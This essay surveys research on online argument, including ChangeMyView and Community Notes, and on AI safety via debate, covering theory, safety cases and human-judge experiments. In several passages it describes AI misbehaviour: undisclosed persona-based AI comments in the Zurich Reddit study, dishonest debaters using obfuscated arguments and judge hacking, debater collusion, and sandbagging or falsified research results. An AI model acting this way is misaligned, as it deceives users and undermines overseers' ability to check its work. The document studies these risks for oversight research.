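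This experiment came closer than the others to measuring whether people were better informed, because it tested their knowledge of the news. None of the five rankings improved their scores, including the one that added news. However, the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

These experiments show that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents, but only by a couple of points out of 100. They also changed what people read, not how they argued. Feeling slightly warmer towards the other party may not make someone readier to concede a point to one of its members.

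Platforms might resist making feeds calmer if it drove people away. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings cut the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but raised it on X by 0.32. Calmer feeds therefore seem to reduce use only slightly, and may not reduce it at all on X.

### Newcomers and silence

A popular social media post may attract hundreds of replies, and nobody expects its author to answer them all. Readers can therefore infer even less from an unanswered question than they could in a correspondence between two people, where it is at least noticeable. The author can also answer the weakest objections and ignore the best one without seeming evasive.

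On social media, other people can join an argument, which makes it harder to hold anyone to a claim. Suppose Marta has said that the village library is empty on Saturdays and also that it is full of queues on Saturdays, and Jon asks her online how both can be true. Her cousin replies that the queues are only in the school holidays. Jon is now arguing with someone who made neither statement and so can't withdraw either. If he refutes the cousin's explanation, Marta can say she never offered it.

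Newcomers may also have missed most of the argument. Alfano expects people who receive information third- or fourth-hand to be more likely to accept hearsay, and someone who joins after seeing a screenshot of one message is in that position.

### Are people more hostile online?

In eight studies with 8,434 participants in total, Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, found that people who are hostile in political discussions online are just as hostile offline. Such people tend to be strongly motivated by status, and politics attracts them in both settings. The studies tested an idea many people hold, that the internet makes its users nastier because they can't see each other's faces and often don't know each other's names.

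Bor and Petersen offer initial evidence that online discussion feels worse than face-to-face discussion partly because more people see the hostility. If 100 people talk politics in a pub at 20 tables of five, and five of those tables have one bully each, the bullies can spoil the evening for 20 others. If the same 100 people share one online thread, everyone reads all five bullies' posts, even though nobody has become ruder.

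Some people also respond by leaving. Khan's research summary, *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, reports that people who were not hostile tended to avoid online political discussions in two of the three samples that tested this. The remaining participants would be more hostile on average than the population, even if no one had become more hostile.

The evidence relies heavily on surveys, in which people may not admit or notice that they behave differently online. Other research suggests that circumstances matter too. In a 2017 experiment, Justin Cheng and colleagues gave people either an easy or a frustrating quiz, then asked them to join an online discussion that opened with either ordinary or abusive comments. Together, a bad mood and abusive comments roughly doubled the rate of abusive posts. This is compatible with Bor and Petersen's finding if moods and abusive comments affect people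 the same way in person, although one abusive comment can provoke many more people online.

Hostility also seems to vary by country. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found that social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies. Many of these countries use the same few platforms, so platform design can't fully explain the differences, but a survey can't show that inequality causes them.

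Quarrels often show early signs of trouble. In 2018, Justine Zhang and colleagues paired discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack with similar ones that stayed civil. Given only the first comment and reply, a program identified the conversation that ended in an attack about 62% of the time, and human readers did so about 72% of the time. Conversations were more likely to end in an attack if they opened with blunt questions or sentences starting with "you", and more likely to stay civil if they opened with thanks, greetings or phrases such as "I think".

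When an editor is asked "Why did you delete my paragraph?" and a quarrel follows, the wording might have caused offence, or the two people might already have disliked each other. People could easily prevent some quarrels caused by wording if they rewrote their first message, but politeness would only hide an existing dislike for a while.

### ChangeMyView

People on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, regularly say that someone has changed their mind, even though the forum has many of the features that seem to make arguments go badly. Its users are mostly anonymous strangers, anyone can join, and onlookers vote comments up or down. The forum opened in January 2013 and had more than 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

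A user starts a discussion by stating a view and explaining the reasons for it in at least 500 characters, or about 80 words. The poster must accept that the view may be wrong and be available to answer replies within three hours. Anyone replying directly to the post must challenge some part of it. The rules forbid insults, accusations of bad faith and comments that contribute nothing, and volunteer moderators remove posts that break them.

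When a comment changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster replies with a delta (Δ), the symbol scientists use for change, and explains what changed and why. A program keeps a public count of each user's deltas, so challengers are rewarded mainly for persuading the poster, though onlookers can still admire a winner. Users also treat conceding as good manners.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 20,000 discussions from the forum's first two and a half years. In one, the poster argued that people should be able to drive at any speed, provided they weren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counted as reckless and how courts would settle who had caused an accident. The delta went to another challenger, who described driving at 65 miles an hour and coming up behind a car doing 40, with barely time to react.

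Among discussions with at least ten replies from challengers, about 30% of posters awarded a delta. The chance rose with the number of challengers, but by less with each one added. More challengers probably bring a wider range of arguments, one of which may persuade the poster. Extra challengers didn't seem to help within a single line of argument, however. When Tan and colleagues compared threads with the same number of replies, from two to four, a single challenger succeeded more often than several did. The newcomers may have distracted the poster or contradicted each other, or weak opening arguments may have drawn more people in.

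Challengers who returned to answer the poster did better than those who wrote once, but only up to a point. About 1 in 3,000 of those who wrote five replies in an exchange with the poster alone won a delta, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did.

Almost all the successes on ChangeMyView come within about five messages from each side, which seems to contradict Temple's expectation that exchanges of that length will fail. But Temple is thinking of disputes that end in a conclusion, whereas a ChangeMyView poster can award a delta for a small qualification and keep most of the original view. The posters have also volunteered to be persuaded.

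The figures don't show that a fifth reply does harm, either. Suppose 1,000 posters each argue with one challenger, only 100 of them can be persuaded, and each reply has a 50% chance of persuading any of those 100 who are still unconvinced. The first reply persuades 50 of the 1,000 posters, or 5%. By the fifth reply, about 906 posters are still unconvinced and only about 6 of them can be persuaded, so that reply persuades about 3, or 0.3%. The success rate falls by more than nine tenths because most of the persuadable posters have already been persuaded, even though each reply is as likely as the first to persuade those who are left.

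Tan and colleagues do not claim causal explanations for any of their observations. To learn whether further rounds help, researchers would have to choose at random which challengers continued. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, but the reason is also unclear. The early challengers may have taken the best arguments, or the poster may have been tired by the time the tenth arrived.

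The researchers compared successful and unsuccessful arguments that used similar words against the same post. The successful ones were usually longer and calmer, contained more links to evidence, and more often included phrases such as "it could be". They also shared fewer of their main words with the original post, perhaps because they introduced considerations the poster hadn't thought of. A program could pick the winner about 65% of the time from the overlap in wording between an opening reply and the post, compared with 60% from length alone. Most of what persuades people must therefore be something else, presumably the arguments themselves.

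It is hard to say how much of the forum's success comes from its rules and how much from its users. Most people who argue on X have not invited anyone to correct them. A delta also does not show that the new view is better than the old one.

### AI comments posing as people

An experiment that became public in April 2025 showed how much the forum depends on trust. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there that were written by language models, without telling the users or asking the moderators. Some comments were written in the voices of invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them.

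In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the rate of human users. They told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data. The moderators, whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, informed the forum and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would pursue legal demands. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

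The researchers had argued that the risk of AI persuasion was serious enough to justify deceiving users, who might have reacted differently if they had known they were in a study. Many users and research ethicists objected that nobody had consented to being manipulated, sometimes on painful subjects.

The results were never peer reviewed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A typical human comment is also a low standard, because many people write comments quickly. Even a reliable result would have been weak evidence that the posters ended up with better views. A poster who is persuaded by a rape victim's account has accepted testimony as evidence, and here the testimony was false. The long letters Temple prefers would offer some protection if the writer cited sources, but none against an invented life story that nobody can check.

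### Private chat between opponents

Anonymous discussion can reduce polarization when there are no onlookers. Aidan Combs and colleagues built a mobile app on which a Democrat and a Republican could discuss immigration or gun control under pseudonyms, and published a test of it in 2023. They randomly offered some people payment to use the app, while others wrote an essay on the same topic. Those who chatted became less polarized than those who wrote essays, and more civil conversations were associated with larger changes.

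The app kept text and anonymity, which people often blame for bad arguments online. It removed the audience, the ranking and the newcomers, and the payment gave both people a reason to keep replying. The result suggests that some of these changes matter more than anonymity, though the experiment didn't test them one at a time. Anonymity may even have helped, because people could agree with the other party without their friends seeing.

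### Community Notes

X also publishes conclusions without a debate, through its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. The writers and raters don't need to reply to each other. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

A program works this out from the pattern of past ratings. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that a user u will give a note n as

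rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the user tends to be, and i_n is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which often resembles the political left and right. If only people on the left like a note, the product f_u × f_n accounts for their approval and i_n stays low. If people at both ends like it, their viewpoints can't explain the ratings, so i_n rises. X generally publishes a note when i_n reaches about 0.4.

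The published notes seem to be fairly accurate, at least on some subjects. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. However, the formula doesn't test accuracy directly, so it would also publish a mistake that people on both sides shared.

A greater weakness is that notes arrive late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a post receives about 46% fewer reposts after a note appears than it otherwise would, but only about 12% fewer over its whole life. This implies that roughly three quarters of the reposting would normally happen before the note arrives.

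The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas studied the programme's records from 2021 to March 2025 and found that more than 90% of notes remained unpublished. Some did not merit publication, but others were accurate and received too few ratings or won approval from only one side. The programme therefore resembles a debate format that reaches few conclusions, most of them correct, and is least likely to reach one on the most divisive questions.

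In 2025, X began letting AI systems write Community Notes, though only people rate them. This could shorten the wait for a first draft, but it won't help much with notes that fail because too few people rate them or because raters on the two sides disagree.

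## Debate as a way of checking AI outputs: the proposal and its theory

Suppose a town asks an AI system for a hundred-page report on whether to raise its flood wall. The councillors can read the report, but they can't check the hydrology. Developers have the same difficulty when they train such a system. They reward the answers they think are good, so if they can't tell good answers from merely plausible ones, they end up rewarding plausible ones. Research on scalable oversight tries to solve this problem, which the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes as giving useful feedback on work that you could neither do nor check yourself.

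Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having one AI system look for flaws in another's answer. The flaws may also be hard to judge, so the system that gave the answer can reply, and the exchange continues until a person without expertise can see which system is right.

### The rules of the game

Two debaters, usually copies of one model, receive a question. Each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers train the model by having it play against itself and reinforcing whatever wins. Once in use, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

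Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters arguing over where a judge should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until a debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, because the judge might have felt sure after any of the earlier statements.

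The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the price of flights. This keeps the open points from multiplying as they do in long correspondence. If the second debater could have won by raising the beaches, it should have done so. A judge who trusts both debaters to choose their best replies can therefore learn something about the arguments he never hears.

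The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and training should lead the model towards it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

The game differs from most debates between people. The rules reward a debater only for winning, so the debaters don't need to persuade each other or agree at the end, and the judge decides the conclusion. A person may gain the most from a debate by changing her mind halfway through, but here a debater that switches its answer from Alaska to Hawaii loses, because its opponent's answer, Bali, was enough to defeat Alaska. The model learns between debates, when training adjusts it. Unlike contestants in a tournament, the debaters can choose their answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.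 A debater also wins by refuting any one of its opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

A debater can also say that the question is too hard, but it has to defend that claim. Suppose the question is who would win a certain board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. One debater says that 100 moves won't settle it. The two then play, and the other debater tries to win within 100 moves. If the game is still going after that, the first debater was right. Without this option, a debater might have to bluff. But if judges accepted the claim too easily, a debater could end any debate by saying that nobody can know.

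### Finding one error among 1,024 steps

A sports club's accounts have 1,024 entries, and the judge knows the opening balance. One AI system, the claimant, gives a closing balance that is £100 too high because it got entry 700 wrong. Another system, the challenger, says the closing balance is wrong. The judge has time to check only one entry.

The challenger asks for the balance after entry 512. The claimant gives the correct figure, so the error must come later. The challenger then asks for the balance halfway through the second half, and so on.

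| Halving | Midpoint entry | Claimant's balance there | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Correct | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | £100 too high | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Correct | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | £100 too high | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Correct | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Correct | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Correct | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | £100 too high | 697 to 700 |
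| 9 | 698 | Correct | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Correct | 700 |

Both systems now accept the balance after entry 699 but disagree about the balance after entry 700. The judge adds entry 700 to the agreed balance and sees that the claimant is wrong. Telling different lies along the way would not have helped the claimant, because the disputed stretch always starts with a balance both accept and ends with one they dispute, so the same must be true of one of its halves.

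Each round of the debate halves the number of entries the judge has to check. If the debate had stopped after one round, he would have had 512 left, and after five he would have had 32. Doubling the length of the accounts adds only one round, so a billion entries would take 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues apply the method to counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, of which 95 are below 500. A debater that claims there are 170 must give a false count for at least one half of the range. The challenger picks that half, and they keep dividing the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

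In both examples the challenger must know the true values at the midpoints. The steps must also give the same results every time they are run. If a simulation of the town's river used random rainfall, two correct runs would give different water levels halfway through, so a difference would not prove that anyone had lied.

### What a judge can decide in principle

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, can describe the theoretical limits of debate. A judge works in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If it grows with the square of the length, for example, doubling the length quadruples the work. With exponential growth, adding a single character might double the work.

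NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a polynomial-time judge can check a short proof whenever the answer is yes. One example is whether a school can fit 200 exams into ten days without giving any pupil two at once. Finding a timetable that works may be very hard, but anyone can check one. An adviser with no opponent can therefore convince the judge by handing over the timetable.

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Showing a good first move doesn't settle this, because the judge also needs to know that it works against every reply.

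In symbols, let q be the question and H(q, …) the judge's decision after hearing the statements. With one unopposed statement x, the answer is yes if

∃x H(q, x)

which means that some x would make the judge accept. With an opponent, it is yes if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so there must be an x that makes the judge accept whatever reply y the opponent chooses. Each further statement adds another "some" or "every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer when both debaters play perfectly. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

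Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. A person isn't an algorithm, and perfect play at Go may require more computing than anyone will ever have. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also notes that few problems come in the form of a two-player game, and it compares debate with factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts small enough to handle. In a debate, the debaters choose which part the person looks at, and they can do this well only if they know where the mistake is.

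### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported on people playing the game with physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. They wanted judges who could reason well but needed help with the physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

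The dishonest debaters found a strategy that the researchers couldn't defeat. Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a ship will arrive by Friday. He splits it in two:

1. The ship called at Lisbon.
2. If the ship called at Lisbon, it will arrive by Friday.

His opponent knows the ship will be late, so she knows that one of these claims is false. If the ship called at Lisbon, the second is false. If it didn't, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition wasn't met. She can't tell which claim to attack unless she knows whether the ship called at Lisbon.

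He can then split each of the two claims in the same way, using another fact that neither debater knows. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. The challenger in the sports club's accounts knew which half to choose each time, but here the honest debater has to guess, and her chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

This is an obfuscated argument, one with an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate. Such arguments do harm because judges can't readily tell them from honest ones. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step being correct, and a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is sound, and another who says it isn't but can't point to the error. If the judge checks a few steps of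 either argument, they will probably all be correct.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument, which already contained about 30 claims. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of the smallest claims to favour the honest side on them, which Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable.

Random checks work better when a bad argument has many flaws. Ten random checks of a 1,000-step argument have about a 65% chance of finding an error if 100 steps are wrong, but only a 1% chance if one step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They doubted that such arguments could justify many important decisions.

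An expert may also know that something is true without having an argument a layperson could follow. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may feel that an approach is going wrong long before she can explain why. This kind of knowledge comes from seeing patterns in many examples, and AI systems learn a great deal that way. Barnes and Christiano think debate is poorly suited to checking it.

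### Judges who make the same mistake

The judge may also err in a predictable direction. If three judges each have an independent 20% chance of error, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if all three tend to believe whoever gives the more exact figure, adding judges won't help, and debaters trained against them will learn to say "37.4%" whether or not it is true. The judges may then be wrong more than 20% of the time, because the debaters learn to exploit the cases in which judges fail.

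In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this exploitation of judges' biases "judge hacking". They cite theoretical work from the same year by Voudouris and colleagues, who showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argued that a jury of varied judges might reduce the danger, which would work only if the judges had different biases.

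Irving and colleagues had already worried that people might believe what they want to hear. A debate follows one line of argument, which may rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggested training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

After the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, someone asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate. The speaker called this a common worry and said that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. The judge can also reject arguments from a debater that breaks agreed rules. Pointing out manipulation should work against a trick that people recognise once somebody explains it, but it won't help with a bias that persists after the explanation.

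### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano had more success dealing with ambiguity. Suppose a debater says the flood wall will hold in "a normal flood". If the opponent later brings up a flood from 1998, the debater can say it wasn't normal. If the opponent objects that the wall would then be useless, the debater can widen the meaning of "normal" again.

Their solution is to save a copy of the AI debater each time it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy whether the 1998 flood counted as normal. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. The debater must either settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so in the human experiments a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

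In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. But this result, like the original one, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano think judges can trust only conclusions about questions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the questions for which a debater could write out a whole proof and a judge could check it, choosing some of the checks at random.

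Cross-examination doesn't help in the ship example, because the dishonest debater can answer every question about Lisbon consistently. A reader suggested that each side write out its full argument beforehand, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage and demand support for it. Another commenter agreed that this would work and thought it close to how people would run debates in practice, but pointed out that it would only work for arguments short enough to write out in full.

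Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring for claims about probability. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead proposed a score based on the logarithm of each probability. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points over its opponent when the event happens and loses about 5.3 when it doesn't, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

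### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras begin from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. In the original theory, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps. The paper sets out rules under which the honest debater needs at most a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that uses far more.

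In the simplest version, one debater follows a procedure that people have specified in advance and writes out every step. The other follows the same procedure and points to the first step that differs. The judge checks that step. With 1,024 entries in the accounts, the debaters could do this without halving, and the judge would still check only one entry.

If the correct answer is no, the debater defending "no" has a feasible strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − s, whatever its opponent does, where s is the greatest chance that the judge wrongly accepts "yes". If s is 10%, the honest debater wins at least 90% of the time. A similar guarantee holds for the honest side when the answer is yes. Other versions allow human judgments to vary by chance, provided that small errors in estimating them would not change the result much.

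These rules avoid the problem with the ship because the dishonest debater can't make up its own way of splitting the question. But they only work if someone can describe a procedure that reaches the answer in steps people understand, and if the debaters can carry out all of it. For many questions that experts answer from experience, no one has such a procedure.

Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers proposed in 2025, allows arguments that are too large to write out. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to identify which is false. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim.

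Suppose the prover presents the 1,024 claims about the ship, and the estimator gives each about a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't confidently pick an estimate to attack. The dishonest side therefore loses the advantage it had when its opponent had to find the flaw.

But an estimator can express the same small doubts about an honest argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,024 claims, all of them true. If the estimator gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 36%, assuming they are independent. The prover would have to convince the judge that each figure should be 100% instead of 99.9%, and few people can assess a difference that small.

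The proof therefore assumes that honest arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. For example, a harbour log, a customs form and a photograph might each be enough to show that the ship docked. If each is 99% reliable and they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. If each is 95% reliable, the chance is still only one in 8,000.

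In an online discussion of the requirements, Irving adds that the prover must know how to answer the claims correctly. Otherwise a mathematician could rewrite a fragile problem in a form with plenty of independent evidence, and the problem would count as stable even if no debater could use that evidence.

It is unclear how many important questions meet these conditions. The honest physics argument that Barnes and Christiano drew up seems not to meet them, because the judge needed to be at least 99% sure of many small claims. Prover-estimator debate shows how an honest debater could beat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, but the debater may not be able to defend a true conclusion that depends on a long, delicate chain of reasoning.

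### How many human judgments debate needs

Training a model may take far more debates than people can judge. Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. They thought this judge could be weaker than the debaters because judging should be easier than debating. However, Carro and colleagues found that the weaker AI judges they tested benefited from debate much less consistently than people did.

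Theorists have also tried to reduce how much a judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the fewest bits (0s or 1s) of the transcript that a judge can read and still decide correctly. For problems that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length about doubles it. Bisecting the accounts follows the same pattern, since a million entries need only twice as many halvings as a thousand.

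*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts the questions a person must answer. It treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that receives a question and returns 0 or 1. The debaters and the judge are computer programs that can consult the oracle, and the aim is to solve a wide range of problems with few consultations. The proposed protocol is "instance-optimal", a term computer scientists use for methods that need close to the least possible resources on each problem, not only on the hardest ones.

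These results suggest that debate need not require an impractical number of human judgments, but they are weaker evidence about how difficult each judgment would be. An oracle gives a definite answer every time, but a councillor might spend a week on "Is this flood risk acceptable?" and answer differently the week after. A few bits of a transcript may also mean little to someone who hasn't read the rest, so a human judge may need to read far more than the theory requires.

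### A safety case with gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work by reporting false results.

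The argument has four parts: the system has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means being mostly honest, the system stays honest in use because the developers keep training it, and the setting can tolerate occasional mistakes.

The first part requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, some assurance that training has tried enough strategies. A model that deliberately played badly might never discover how to expose certain lies, and developers could wrongly conclude that there were none. The second part requires good human judgments and a solution to obfuscated arguments. They argue that if all these conditions hold, debate achieves outer alignment, meaning that training rewards the behaviour people want. A system might still learn a different goal that earns the same rewards, so the third part relies on continued training.

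The last part limits where the argument applies. If a system writes 10,000 research reports and is honest in 99.9% of them, about ten are dishonest. That may be acceptable if other researchers repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the results, but a single dishonest report could be disastrous if it persuaded the company to switch off its safety controls.

Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch because several of its conditions are unsolved research problems. For now, the sketch is useful because it shows which of these problems matter. Prover-estimator debate, for example, would help with obfuscated arguments but not with a model that held back during training.

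Even a perfectly truthful system might not do what its users want. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* rejects the argument that users could just ask such a system for the right thing to do. A judge can see what a user asked for but not what the user meant, and the user may be mistaken about what she wants. People value different things, so a debater can't know which arguments are relevant without knowing whom it is advising.

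### Yudkowsky's objections and Irving's position

Irving disputed Yudkowsky's pessimism about superalignment in their August 2026 debate. That pessimism rests on more fundamental reasons than the missing parts of the safety case. Yudkowsky published a long list of his reasons in 2022, and two of them directly concern debate as a way of checking AI outputs.

One objection to debate is that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate. Yudkowsky argued that setting two systems against each other will stop working if they can reason about each other's code, because they can then act as one. Two debaters might both leave out a fact that neither wants people to know, as two political candidates might if they shared a donor.

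The zero-sum scoring used by Irving and colleagues gives debaters some reason not to collude. If both keep quiet, each might win half the time, but a debater that breaks the agreement and exposes the other might win 90% of the time. Because the debaters can't both raise their scores by cooperating, they would need a goal outside the game to make collusion worthwhile. Training that rewards only winning should discourage such goals, but Yudkowsky worries that training can't be relied on to produce the goals developers intend. Copies of one model may also make the same choice in the same situation, in which case neither could gain an advantage by being the only one to speak up.

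His other objection is that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, and a system that learns from their ratings learns the errors too. Irving and colleagues largely share this concern, but they hope the judge's task will be so simple by the end of a debate that the errors rarely matter. That hope is convincing when the judge has to add up accounts, but less convincing when the judge has to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

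Other critics add that a system capable of planning how to win might do so by attacking the computer that runs the debate or by tampering with the judge's decision. The theoretical results don't cover this because they assume the debaters can only make statements. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that developers would need other methods alongside debate even if debate worked.

Much of the dispute is about whether a combination of partial safeguards can be good enough. Irving has kept working on the parts separately, and co-authored both the newer protocols and the safety-case sketch. The proofs support him to the extent that they show an honest debater can win under stated conditions, including some in which its opponent has far more computing power. But they give no reason to think that systems as capable as those Yudkowsky fears would meet those conditions.

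Experiments could test some of them. Irving wants more trials with human participants and sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. He thinks the experiments since the original work have been too weak to detect the problem, so their failure to find it is little reassurance.

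## Debate as a way of checking AI outputs: the experiments

To find out whether debate helps a judge, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. They also need a baseline, and most use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually give the adviser the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time, the same as a judge who tossed a coin.

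The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human ratings, where nobody argues against the model's answer. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent probably helped. But a misleading consultant can make judges do worse than they would unaided, so some studies also measure how well judges do alone.

### Judges who could not read the story

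In the first trials, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard comprehension questions about long texts, along with arguments for competing answers. They tried one turn of argument per side and then two, but neither detectably improved people's accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters writing for judges who could not see the text. The texts in this kind of trial are short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters have read the story and can show the judge quotations verified as genuine. Judges were right more often with debate than with consultancy, though not when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models did help, whether the judges were people or weaker models. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as one would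 expect if arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a lie.

But hiding the story makes the judge's task unusual. Suppose the question is whether a lodger stole a ring, and one debater quotes a line that puts the lodger on a train that evening. A judge who hasn't read the story then has the decisive fact and hardly needs to weigh the arguments. If she could read the story herself, she would learn less from the quotation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage comes from debaters supplying evidence rather than from better checking. The councillors with the report on their flood wall have a different problem, since no text is hidden from them.

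In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question on their own.

### People judging short debates

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. Their five experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote both sides of every debate.

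Each participant first gave a general belief, for example about whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted about half the judges to start with a false belief, so they chose unfamiliar topics and, if needed, randomly dropped people from whichever belief group was larger. The judges then chose between two narrower statements, in this example: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Finally, they read a debate over the two statements, in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

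| Format and general belief at the start | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is easy to misread because the judges began below chance (50%). If all 92 had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, about 50% would have been right, which is more than half of the improvement. The individual answers show that the judges did better than that. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and only four of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one, compared with about 19 of the 38 if they had tossed a coin.

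The final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, because with 92 judges chance could easily move the figure by ten points in either direction. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The consultancy group had less room to improve, because it started ten points higher and had fewer people who held a false general belief. People who began with a false belief were still wrong more than half the time after reading a debate.

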